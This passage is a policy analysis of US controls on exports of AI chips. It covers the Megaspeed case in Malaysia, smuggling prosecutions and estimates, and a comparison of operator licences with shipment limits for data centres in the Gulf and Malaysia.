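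On 10 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said the ministry had not opened an investigation because nobody had presented evidence of a breach of Malaysian law. Three days later the ministry said it was checking with customs whether chips had left the country illegally. It also corrected Megaspeed's December 2025 claim that inspections by BIS, Nvidia and the ministry had found no illicit transfers. The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* reported that the ministry's visits were routine monitoring and cleared nobody. A suspect can use even a routine visit as a defence, so inspectors need to state in writing what they checked.

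For most of the period, Malaysia had few rules to enforce. It requires no permit to import AI chips, and it began requiring one to re-export American chips in July 2025, a month after Nvidia cut Megaspeed off. After the US listed the seven companies, the government advised data centres not to host or serve them and pointed out that only two were Malaysian, as Tan reports in *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (2026).

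Commercial partners also reacted. Bridge Data Centres removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian facilities in February 2026, nine months before the listing, and American banks that had lent to the site tightened their loan terms. DayOne, another landlord, told lenders after the listing that it would end, within 90 days, Speedmatrix's contracts for 18 megawatts, according to The Straits Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs*. That is enough power for about 9,000 chips at two kilowatts each.

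Eviction creates another problem, which is where the servers go next. If Speedmatrix defaulted, Apex could try to claim the equipment that secures its agreement. Any transfer of controlled chips to Apex would need a BIS licence, but a Malaysian court handling a debt claim might not block a transfer without one.

### Prosecuted cases

The largest American case so far concerns Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, and two others. In March 2026 the Justice Department announced their arrest for allegedly routing about $2.5 billion of servers to China through a front company in Southeast Asia. The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* notes that Supermicro itself faces no charges. In November the department had nothing to add to its March announcement.

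In a smaller case that moved faster, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Justice Department, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and investigators in the wider operation seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. The guilty plea came five months after the last of those shipments. Hsu was in the United States, where prosecutors could reach his warehouse, bank records and phone.

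Singapore charged three men in February 2025 with fraud over servers worth about $390 million. By July 2026 it had charged four people and four companies in such cases. The offences carry up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors alleged that the accused had deceived the supplier about the buyer, so the cases did not require enforcing an American export rule. Other host countries with ordinary fraud laws could do the same.

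Prosecutors describe the same basic pattern in these schemes. A company outside China claims to be the final user, and the goods then go to someone else.

### How many chips get away

Nobody counts smuggled chips directly, so every total is an estimate. The best known is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a Center for a New American Security report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist. It estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because Grunewald and Fist had to infer it from reported cases and other indirect evidence.

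In July 2025 the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted processors had reached China in three months. At roughly $40,000 a chip, including its share of the server, that is about 25,000 chips, or 100,000 a year if the pace held. The figure is a minimum for one quarter, so it is consistent with Grunewald and Fist's median. The later estimate of more than 450,000 chips over 2024 and 2025 implies that the traffic grew, that the first estimate was low, or both.

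If all 140,000 chips were H100s, they would total 2.2 billion TPP, nearly three times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country over three years. None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The totals also give a crude estimate of how much chip smuggling is prosecuted. At the same $40,000 a chip, the Liaw and Hsu cases together involve about 66,500 chips, or 15% of 450,000. This is rough because it treats every charge as proved and includes Hsu's attempted exports. The share of smugglers caught may be lower, since prosecutors naturally go after big schemes first. Still, the estimate suggests that most diverted chips never appear in an American indictment.

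### The supercomputer controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried to control powerful computers abroad before. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers and set limits in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), the predecessor of TPP. Close allies could buy freely and embargoed states could buy almost nothing. In the third tier, which included China, India, Russia and Israel, civilian buyers needed a licence for computers above 7,000 MTOPS and military buyers needed one for computers above 2,000.

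Licences for the most powerful computers could include safeguard conditions similar to those used at AI data centres, such as physical security, limits on who could log in, and usage records. In 1997 Congress, dissatisfied with how the sales were going, required exporters to give the Commerce Department advance notice of third-tier sales above 2,000 MTOPS and told the department to visit every such computer after delivery.

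In the first year, the department managed to visit only about a quarter of the nearly 400 computers delivered, according to *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), as the audit office was then called. Many of the others were in China, which had agreed to such visits only in June 1998.

Inspection visits also revealed less than Congress had hoped. GAO warned in 1998 that an inspector could confirm where a computer was but not how it was being used. *Post-Shipment Verification Provides Limited Assurance That Dual-Use Items Are Being Properly Used* (2004), GAO's review of all kinds of dual-use goods, found that over three years the department had checked 428 licences for countries of concern, about 6% of those it had approved. Officials often did not check whether the buyer was keeping to the licence conditions, and some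 host governments restricted their access.

Technology then overtook the thresholds. By January 2001 the limit for the third tier had risen to 85,000 MTOPS, and in 2002 it reached 190,000, 27 times the 1996 civilian limit. In December 2000 GAO called the system ineffective, partly because buyers could link ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed a controlled machine.

The 1990s precedent is discouraging about inspection visits, but it is an imperfect match. The few hundred computers involved were scattered among many small buyers, and a workstation in a university basement is harder to find than a 100-megawatt data centre. AI chips are also harder to replace with ordinary hardware. The precedent is closest for the rules on users, because inspectors then also struggled to tell what work a machine was doing.

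The controls did catch some breaches. A computer that Sun Microsystems had sold through Hong Kong turned up at a military-linked institute in Changsha, and the United States got it back. IBM's Russian subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 to supplying a nuclear weapons laboratory and paid $8.5 million. Silicon Graphics, which had supplied another Russian weapons laboratory in 1996, pleaded guilty in 2003. Compared with these cases, 26 months from suspicion to sanction is not unusually slow.

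### The penalties available

| Penalty | Whom it hurts | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, or about $375,000 if that is more | Companies with assets that US authorities can reach | BIS may be unable to collect from others |
| Prison for up to 20 years and criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation | People the United States can arrest | Prosecutors need proof beyond reasonable doubt |
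| Entity List | Any foreign company BIS names | Installed chips keep running |
| Loss of approval, such as G42's exemption | Approved operators | It stops only later deliveries |
| Halt by the supplier | Buyers that depend on one maker | It rests on the supplier's own judgement |
| Measures against the host country | Every operator there | It punishes those who complied |

Large companies have paid serious fines. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for sales to Huawei, which BIS said was more than twice its estimated profit on them. Seagate is an American-run company with customers and bank accounts in the United States, which gave it strong reasons to settle that a cloud company in Johor might not have.

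Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that BIS had added Megaspeed to the Entity List without the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes, however, that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips made in Taiwan, so the omission matters mainly for weaker ones. The listing also carries a presumption that BIS should refuse licence applications, which the new licence requirement for Malaysia and Singapore lacks.

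A second gap concerns companies that BIS does not name. In September 2025 the agency extended the list to any subsidiary at least half owned by listed companies, but it suspended that rule within weeks as part of a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the suspension in place until 10 January 2027. Megaspeed's 2024 accounts show seven subsidiaries, and BIS named four of them. One of the other three, Megaspeed International Sdn Bhd, is a cloud-hosting company in Malaysia. BIS listed an Indonesian subsidiary with a similar name under Malaysia, so it may have confused the two.

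BIS has also threatened trade and licensing measures against host countries that tolerate evasion of the remote access rule. Malaysia has 117 approved data centres, and the United States is its largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion in the first nine months of 2026 compared with about RM38 billion from China. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes a property consultant in Johor who says that projects relying on Chinese customers could now struggle to find funding. Investors had pulled back before BIS punished any country, so the threat alone has some effect. Carrying it out would damage the goodwill Washington needs for inspections.

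### When a breach pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic logic in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A breach is profitable on average when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of punishment. A fine of twice the profit, as in Seagate's case, therefore deters a company that considers only profit if the company thinks its chance of being punished is above 50%.

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that an operator could earn $50 million from a $100 million contract that its licence forbids. The maximum fine would be $200 million. BIS would also stop deliveries of chips that the operator has ordered and expects to make $800 million in profit from.

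| Stage | Fine | Future profit at risk | Total penalty | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No chips delivered | $200m | $800m | $1,000m | 5% |
| Half delivered | $200m | $400m | $600m | 8.3% |
| Half delivered, and rival chips would save half the lost profit | $200m | $200m | $400m | 12.5% |
| All delivered | $200m | $0 | $200m | 25% |

Although the shipments stay the same size and the rule never changes, BIS needs to catch five times as many breaches at the end of the order as at the beginning to deter them. If the real chance of being caught were 15%, close to the crude figure for smuggled chips, a breach would become profitable once about five-sixths of the order had arrived. If BIS could not collect the fine, a breach would become profitable before 60% had arrived, and once the last chip arrived, the calculation would include no penalty.

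If an operator expects BIS to take two years to penalise a breach, and expects its chip order to be fully delivered by then, it can ignore the risk of losing undelivered chips, even if it commits the breach on the first day. A supplier can act sooner because it can stop shipments on a suspicion, as Nvidia did when it refused to sell to Megaspeed.

Managers do not act on calculation alone, and the model leaves out what they fear most, such as prison and the harm that suspicion alone can do to a company that needs lenders. DayOne suffered that harm when plans for its American share sale stalled. Criminologists generally find that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, as Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). For chips, that favours spending on investigators over raising the maximum fine.

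### Leverage after delivery

G42 has a lot to lose by breaking the rules now, because the Emirati campus has received only its first deliveries. Once the halls are full, BIS can still withhold spare parts, but few chips fail. At the 0.45% annual failure rate measured at an American supercomputing centre, an operator without replacements would lose little more than 2% of its chips in five years.

New generations of hardware restore some of this leverage. Once an operator's chips are four years old and its competitors have newer ones, it needs Washington's permission again to upgrade, unless it can buy elsewhere. For now it mostly can't. The Institute for Progress estimated China's domestic output this year at the equivalent of about a quarter of a million H200s, and Chinese companies want those chips for themselves. If Huawei could supply Gulf and Malaysian data centres at scale, operators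 cut off by Washington could buy Huawei's chips instead of going without new ones.

To slow the decline, Washington could tie each year's chips to the buyer's record, as Hussain suggested for the UAE. It could also require an operator to deposit a bond in an American bank, and BIS would keep the money after a proven breach. In the example above, an $800 million bond would keep the total penalty at $1 billion or more until the operator got its money back. Few operators would agree to lock up that much, though one that badly wanted chips might accept a smaller sum. The operator would have to post the bond before the first delivery, because after the last one it would have no reason to pay.

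## Whether operator licences can replace limits on shipments

Whether conditions on an operator can replace a limit on shipments depends on the limit's purpose. American officials have had at least four aims: to keep compute from companies from restricted countries, to keep most frontier computing (the huge clusters that train the most advanced models) in the United States, to limit what a host government could seize or command, and to keep some bargaining power.

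Officials have not always distinguished between slowing China's AI development and keeping the biggest data centres in the United States. The National (2025) reported that Alan Estevez, who headed BIS when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, answered Nvidia's criticism of the rule in January 2025 by saying that the chip controls were all about impeding China's ability to build large language models. But BIS also capped chip exports to Poland and Israel, and it tied the ceiling for approved operators to the size of the largest training clusters. Those choices make more sense if BIS also wanted the biggest data centres at home.

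### Which tool suits which aim

Operator licences are better than shipment limits at keeping compute from companies from restricted countries. A country could stay under a cap of 50,000 H100s and still rent every one of them to customers in Shenzhen, unless some other rule forbade it. Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Janet Egan argued in a December 2023 comment to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, that rules on cloud access offer "greater flexibility and precision" than controls on physical chips. An operator can turn away one customer, restrict another to a few hundred chips and close an account the same day.

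The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls it logically inconsistent to restrict chip sales while leaving the chips' computing power open to remote users.

Neither operator licences nor limits on shipments achieve much if the US government approves the sales. In November 2026 a House committee said that the United States had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters headline that CFR reproduces. That is close to the ceiling IAPS had estimated for H200s.

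Keeping frontier computing in the exporting country requires a limit on quantity, because an operator could obey every condition about customers, guards and reports while running the largest cluster in the world. Heim, by then at the Rand Corporation, calculated that the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi could support up to 2.5 million B200s, more than any other AI infrastructure project announced at the time, according to The National (2025). At 36,000 TPP each, those chips would have the computing power of about 5.7 million H100s.

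Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, consider tens of thousands of chips over two to three years a manageable risk. They warn that more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Gulf companies on track to build frontier-scale data centres, and that more than a million for one company could be enough for the world's largest training cluster.

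Limits on shipments also guard against seizure better than operator licences do, because they reduce the number of chips a government could take. An operator's promises to BIS would not stop its own government from sending police to seize its chips. In the UAE, the government would not need to seize chips, since its armed forces can buy AI chips without a licence.

Washington's bargaining power depends on the partner wanting chips that Washington can still withhold, so a licence for an unlimited quantity removes it. A low cap that will never rise also wastes it, because the partner gains nothing by complying. Washington has the most influence when the partner expects more chips but has to earn them, which requires both a limit on shipments and a set of conditions.

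### The case for relying on conditions

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, argued for the administration in Riyadh in May 2025 that the United States did not need to block the spread of its chips to manage security risks, according to Reuters. He complained that the AI Diffusion Rule "literally restricted the diffusion or proliferation of American technology".

The strongest argument for operator licences is that Washington worries about a small number of users, while a country cap applies equally to a hospital group in Warsaw and a front company. A licensing officer can refuse the front company and let the hospital buy. Chip makers then keep the sale, and American cloud companies can follow their customers abroad. At $40,000 a chip, the price used earlier for smuggled hardware, the 500,000 chips a year reported for the UAE would be worth $20 billion.

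A cap can also send buyers to China, as Nvidia and AMD warned before the AI Diffusion Rule was rescinded. Egan (2025) notes in *Global Compute and National Security*, written after she moved to CNAS, that China is investing nearly $100 billion in chip production through one state fund and that close American allies now want compute from elsewhere. Chavez (2025) adds in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that the Gulf deals put American technology into a region where China had made inroads, and that the time for such deals may be running out.

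G42 is the best evidence that conditions can change how an operator behaves. Its agreement with Microsoft required it to adopt know-your-customer checks that exclude Chinese entities. Chavez reports that G42 then went further than that. It shed its Chinese hardware and investments, and also committed to screening business partners against the US government's consolidated list of restricted parties.

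But G42 did this while waiting for chips whose export BIS could refuse. The example supports the use of conditions, and also suggests that a limit on shipments made G42 willing to accept them.

The evidence on Chinese suppliers is mixed. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that the decision to sell H200s to China eases Chinese companies' shortage of compute but does not seem to have altered China's push to make its own chips. China is unusually hard to keep reliant on American chips, since its government wants independence and has chip makers to protect. The UAE has no chip maker comparable to Huawei, so American sales might keep it reliant for longer.

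The UAE is unlikely to commit itself entirely, though, since a Gulf state can buy American chips and keep looking for alternatives. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) quotes the technology analyst Jimmy Goodrich as saying that Gulf states would always be "hedging their bets and not picking a side". The state-linked investor MGX has since put more money into a data centre near Paris anchored by the French AI company Mistral.

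### The case against

Critics of replacing shipment limits with operator licences argue mainly that licences require BIS to check how chips are used abroad, whereas it has nothing to inspect in Abu Dhabi if it blocks the shipment. BIS had 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, and the operators hold nearly all the evidence about who uses their machines. American ownership does not solve this problem because, as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out, American cloud companies also have limited visibility into what their customers do.

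Licence conditions can also end while the chips are still in use. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that the UAE rule removed limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centres, because BIS had imposed those limits through export licences that approved buyers no longer needed. Four months later, the remote access rule set a general limit, but it lets restricted-country companies use up to 12 million TPP. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return for its better status. Just Security also notes that the 2025 approvals came after the UAE's national security adviser had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the Trump and Witkoff families. Whether or not the purchase influenced the approvals, the strictness of an operator's licence depends on how strict the officials who administer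 it want to be.

Chris McGuire of CFR objects to the companies buying the chips. In February 2026 he said of H200 sales to China that it was "hard to see how Commerce could approve these sales", because the buyers had ties to Chinese security services and the United States was itself short of compute (The National, 2026). By 24 November, judging from the title of a television interview listed by CFR, he was arguing that the real scandal at Nvidia was the sale of billions of dollars of chips to Chinese shell companies. Operator licensing has the same weakness, because BIS could approve a shell company that never intended to keep the licence conditions.

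In May 2025, Senate Democrats argued that the Gulf deals deprived American developers of "highly sought-after chips needed here", as quoted by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Licence conditions on an Emirati operator do not address that complaint about supply.

Few of these critics want limits on chip numbers alone. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also want operators to cut financial ties to China, follow the National Security Agency's guidance on securing AI systems, and report regularly on where their chips are. They would let Chinese customers keep using foreign clouds for ordinary purposes, so that they stay dependent on those clouds. A sceptical analysis in ChinaTalk conceded that the Gulf deals might be better than the available alternatives if the security arrangements "will actually stick". Heim's two positions are also compatible, since he preferred cloud rules for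 deciding who uses the compute and pointed to the number of chips when discussing how much compute would be in Abu Dhabi.

The critics' asymmetry is only partial, because shipment limits also need policing, among distributors and at borders instead of inside data centres. China has faced the strictest American shipment controls of any large market, yet smugglers still took an estimated 450,000 advanced chips there in two years. A shipment limit avoids monitoring costs only for chips that BIS refuses to license and nobody diverts.

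### What host countries want

Host governments mostly prefer conditions to caps, even though a cap requires nothing inside the country and a licence can bring American inspectors, customer lists and rules about which engineers may enter a data centre. The Gulf states have accepted some of this because they want large numbers of chips. A source told The National in May 2025 that "approved UAE entities will have access to the chips they need", but Just Security reports that by early summer 2026 Emirati leaders were increasingly frustrated with Washington over delays, among other things.

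Saudi Arabia's plans would be hard to reconcile with a limit on shipments. Chavez reports that Humain wants to process 7% of the world's AI workloads by 2030 and has projected 6.6 gigawatts of capacity. At two kilowatts per chip, that would power about 3.3 million chips. Saudi officials describe Humain's first 18,000 chips as a sovereign asset for training national models, so they would probably resist a condition that gave an American company daily control.

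Egan suggests easing this conflict with privacy-preserving technology that addresses partners' worries about sovereignty. That could help with audits, where an operator might prove a total without revealing each customer, but it would not help with a government that objects to Washington's ability to cut off its supply.

### One deployment, four events

To compare operator licences with shipment limits, suppose a state-backed operator in a friendly country wants 100,000 GB300s. Chavez gives about that number for the first phase of Stargate UAE, the data centre G42 is building for OpenAI. At 54,000 TPP each, the chips total 5.4 billion TPP, or about 341,000 H100s. That is slightly more than the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed an approved national operator by 2027, and a little below the 400,000 that worries Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy.

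Suppose also that Washington has three options. It can approve 35,000 chips, the number it approved for G42 in 2025, without conditions. It can license the operator for all 100,000, with customer checks, reports and inspections. Or it can approve 35,000 with those conditions and withhold the rest. General US law, including the remote access rule, applies in every case.

| Event | Shipment limit: 35,000 chips | Operator licence: 100,000 chips | Both: 35,000 chips with conditions |
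| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The operator quietly serves a barred customer | Smaller loss, but BIS has no reports to check | Larger loss, with records that BIS can audit | Smaller loss, with records that BIS can audit |
| The host government takes control of the site | It gains 1.9 billion TPP | It gains 5.4 billion TPP | It gains 1.9 billion TPP and forfeits the other 65,000 chips |
| Washington relaxes its policy | More chips can ship, over months | Conditions may end at once for all 100,000 | Conditions may end for 35,000, and more can ship |
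| A new chip generation arrives | A cap in TPP holds, while a cap in chips loosens | BIS regains leverage, but the old chips remain | BIS regains leverage over a smaller stock |

Suppose the operator rents a fifth of its chips to a company it should refuse, and the chips last four years. Under the shipment limit alone, the customer gets 7,000 chips. If nobody ever checks, it keeps them for all 48 months, which gives it 336,000 chip-months. Under the operator licence alone, it gets 20,000 chips until BIS ends the arrangement. If BIS takes 16.8 months to end it, the customer gets the same amount of compute under either policy, because 20,000 × 16.8 is also 336,000.

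The licence therefore does better only if BIS ends the breach within about 17 months. BIS took 26 months to go from visiting Megaspeed's data centres to listing the company, and a listing does not evict a tenant. If the cap were 70,000 chips, BIS would have nearly 34 months, so licence conditions compare well with a loose cap but poorly with a tight one. If BIS used both tools and took 17 months to end the breach, the leak would be about 118,000 chip-months.

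Assuming that nobody checks understates how well the shipment limit would work, since an informant or a journalist could still expose the operator. It also overstates how well the licence would work, because it presumes that the operator would drop the customer when BIS objected.

If the host government seizes the site, the licence conditions immediately stop having any effect. The government would hold the equivalent of about 119,000 H100s under the shipment limit and about 341,000 under the licence. Even the smaller number would be useful to an army. El Capitan, the American supercomputer that simulates nuclear weapons, runs on 44,000 AMD chips, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. A cap of tens of thousands of chips can keep a host government from the frontier of AI but not from modelling weapons or analysing intelligence. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy doubt that a cap strict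 enough to prevent those uses is practical, because so many countries can already rent clusters of this size.

To use seized chips well, the government would also need engineers, software and a model to train, and foreign staff might leave. It would lose future deliveries too, so holding back 65,000 of the 100,000 chips gives it more to lose. If it already had all 100,000, it would lose only the next generation of chips.

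Washington can reverse either shipment limits or conditions on installed chips, but lifting shipment limits takes longer to have an effect. After BIS lifts a limit, the chips still have to be made and installed in a finished data centre. G42's chips took almost six months to arrive after approval, and a delay like that would give Congress or a new administration some time to object. Conditions on installed chips can lapse on the day a rule takes effect. Congress could make these conditions more durable by writing them into statute. BIS can make them somewhat more durable by putting them in a general end-use rule, as it did in November, instead of in individual licences.

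A later administration that wanted to tighten controls again could restore the customer rules for everyone, but it could not retrieve chips already shipped. Because losing the shipment limit is irreversible, it matters which of the two tools fails first.

If the next generation of chips has twice the TPP of the GB300, a limit of 35,000 chips would allow twice as much compute, while a limit of 1.9 billion TPP would allow 17,500 of the new chips. If BIS counts installed chips, the operator would have to retire its GB300s to make room, and BIS would want to know who bought the old chips. AI chips last only three to five years, so under the operator licence the company needs BIS's approval again to stay competitive. Before releasing new racks, BIS could ask for the old racks' serial numbers or for the racks themselves.

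Every policy becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Egan reports that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years, 35,000 GB300s could train a model that would have needed 280,000 at the start. A cap can still keep operators behind the frontier, since the frontier moves too, but it cannot indefinitely deny a government a particular military ability.

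### Staged deliveries

The combined policy's obvious fault is that the operator has only 35,000 of the 100,000 chips it wanted. BIS could release the rest in stages after inspections. If the full order were split into five batches of 20,000, for example, BIS might allow the second batch while it audits the first, and hold the third until that audit succeeds. If the first audit failed, the operator would have 40,000 chips and BIS would still hold back 60,000.

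Such a schedule need not leave halls empty for long, because operators already build in phases and an audit can run while electricians finish the next hall. While chips are scarce, a delay costs the supplier little, because another customer will take the batch. The operator rightly bears the cost of a failed audit.

Each audit would have to cover the operator's users as well as its hardware, and BIS would have to publish the criteria for failure in advance. Otherwise, when an operator failed, its country's foreign ministry would call the result politically motivated, sometimes correctly.

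Shipping chips in stages deters breaches less once the last batch arrives, because the operator then has less to lose. BIS could hold back the final batch until the operator had run the others for a year without a violation, and treat the next generation of chips as a sixth stage. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would go further and refuse any deal that did not leave Washington with the information and leverage to end chip access after a violation. They expected foreign governments to resist this, but thought Washington probably had more leverage then than it would have for years.

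The 2025 approvals for G42 could have worked as a first stage. But BIS lifted the licence requirement in July 2026, when only one batch had reached G42, so it gave up control over later batches after two months' experience with the first.

### Ceilings for each operator

Washington could also cap chips by company instead of by country. Splitting them among competing operators makes frontier development less likely to move abroad. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that it also makes seizure harder, because a government could not easily nationalise several data centres and join them together. They still want an overall limit, since a determined state could pool the chips.

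The reported division of the UAE's chips loosely follows this idea. G42 would get 100,000 of the 500,000 chips a year, and American companies would get the rest. If the chips are GB300s, G42's share comes to 5.4 billion TPP a year. After three years it could have the equivalent of a million H100s, the size at which Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected a cluster to be the world's largest. American developers' clusters have grown since they wrote, but a yearly ceiling that doesn't limit the installed total would still leave open whether G42 could build the largest.

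The drawback is that a barred customer could more easily split its rentals among many small operators. BIS would give up some protection against customers to gain protection against the host government.

### American ownership and operation

A third compromise is to let the host country have the data centre and put an American company in charge of the computers. The four Gulf projects in Chavez's brief show that this arrangement can take very different forms.

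| Project | Who runs the building | Who runs the computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and G42, UAE | G42 | Microsoft, for its Azure cloud |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies, as planned |
| Amazon and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Not disclosed | Amazon runs the cloud; Humain builds and runs language models |
| Nvidia and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain | Humain |

Microsoft has the most developed arrangement. It runs its own cloud inside G42's building under the terms of an export licence, and a joint compliance committee is meant to meet every quarter. However, its assurance agreement with G42 appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates, and not G42's other projects. According to Chavez, Stargate UAE had no equivalent agreement in October 2025.

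Some US officials wanted to deny G42 direct access to chips, according to Middle East Eye, citing the Wall Street Journal. BIS instead approved the company and asked it to become American. Just Security reports that Emirati officials have promised majority ownership by US investors, which would give Washington greater oversight of it.

Having an American company run a data centre abroad helps most with keeping out barred customers, because a US court can reach the company that opens the accounts. It helps less against the host government, which would still control the power supply and the police. It does nothing to keep frontier computing in the United States, and licence conditions cannot remove the risk of military attack on a site abroad. After the war with Iran began, Iranian drones and missiles struck data centres in the Gulf, and Just Security reported in July that Amazon's servers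 in Bahrain and the UAE had been offline since early March.

### The president's threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November 2026, President Trump proposed something close to the opposite of having American companies operate data centres abroad. "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries," he said, then added that they could do so but would face "a tremendous tax". He also said he would not allow a planned data centre in Finland. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he had not yet told his own officials.

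No policy appears to have followed by early December. The White House's summary of the briefing did not explain how a restriction would work, and only Congress can impose a tax, as The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026) pointed out, citing Tom's Hardware. Three days after the remarks, Hale's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* (2026) still treated the ban as something the president was looking to do. WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad* reports that Republicans had just lost both houses of Congress in the midterm elections and that about three-quarters of voters opposed a new data centre in their own community. A Congress elected by those voters may not want to push companies to build more data centres in the United States.

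If the proposal became policy, it would limit shipments to American companies, the operators that BIS trusts most. BIS had just exempted them from the new licence requirement in Malaysia and four other countries. In the UAE, a ban that American companies obeyed would remove the buyers of a reported 400,000 chips a year and leave only G42, an Emirati company, with 100,000. G42's share would rise from a fifth of the chips to all of them. The president said he feared that China would take the data centres, but a tax on American companies would not affect Megaspeed or any other foreign operator with Chinese customers.

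The AI Diffusion Rule already contained a detailed version of his idea, as it required approved American companies to keep at least half of their AI computing power at home. Finland was among the allies, so the data centre there would have counted only towards the half that could go abroad. BIS had formally rescinded the rule the day before the president spoke.
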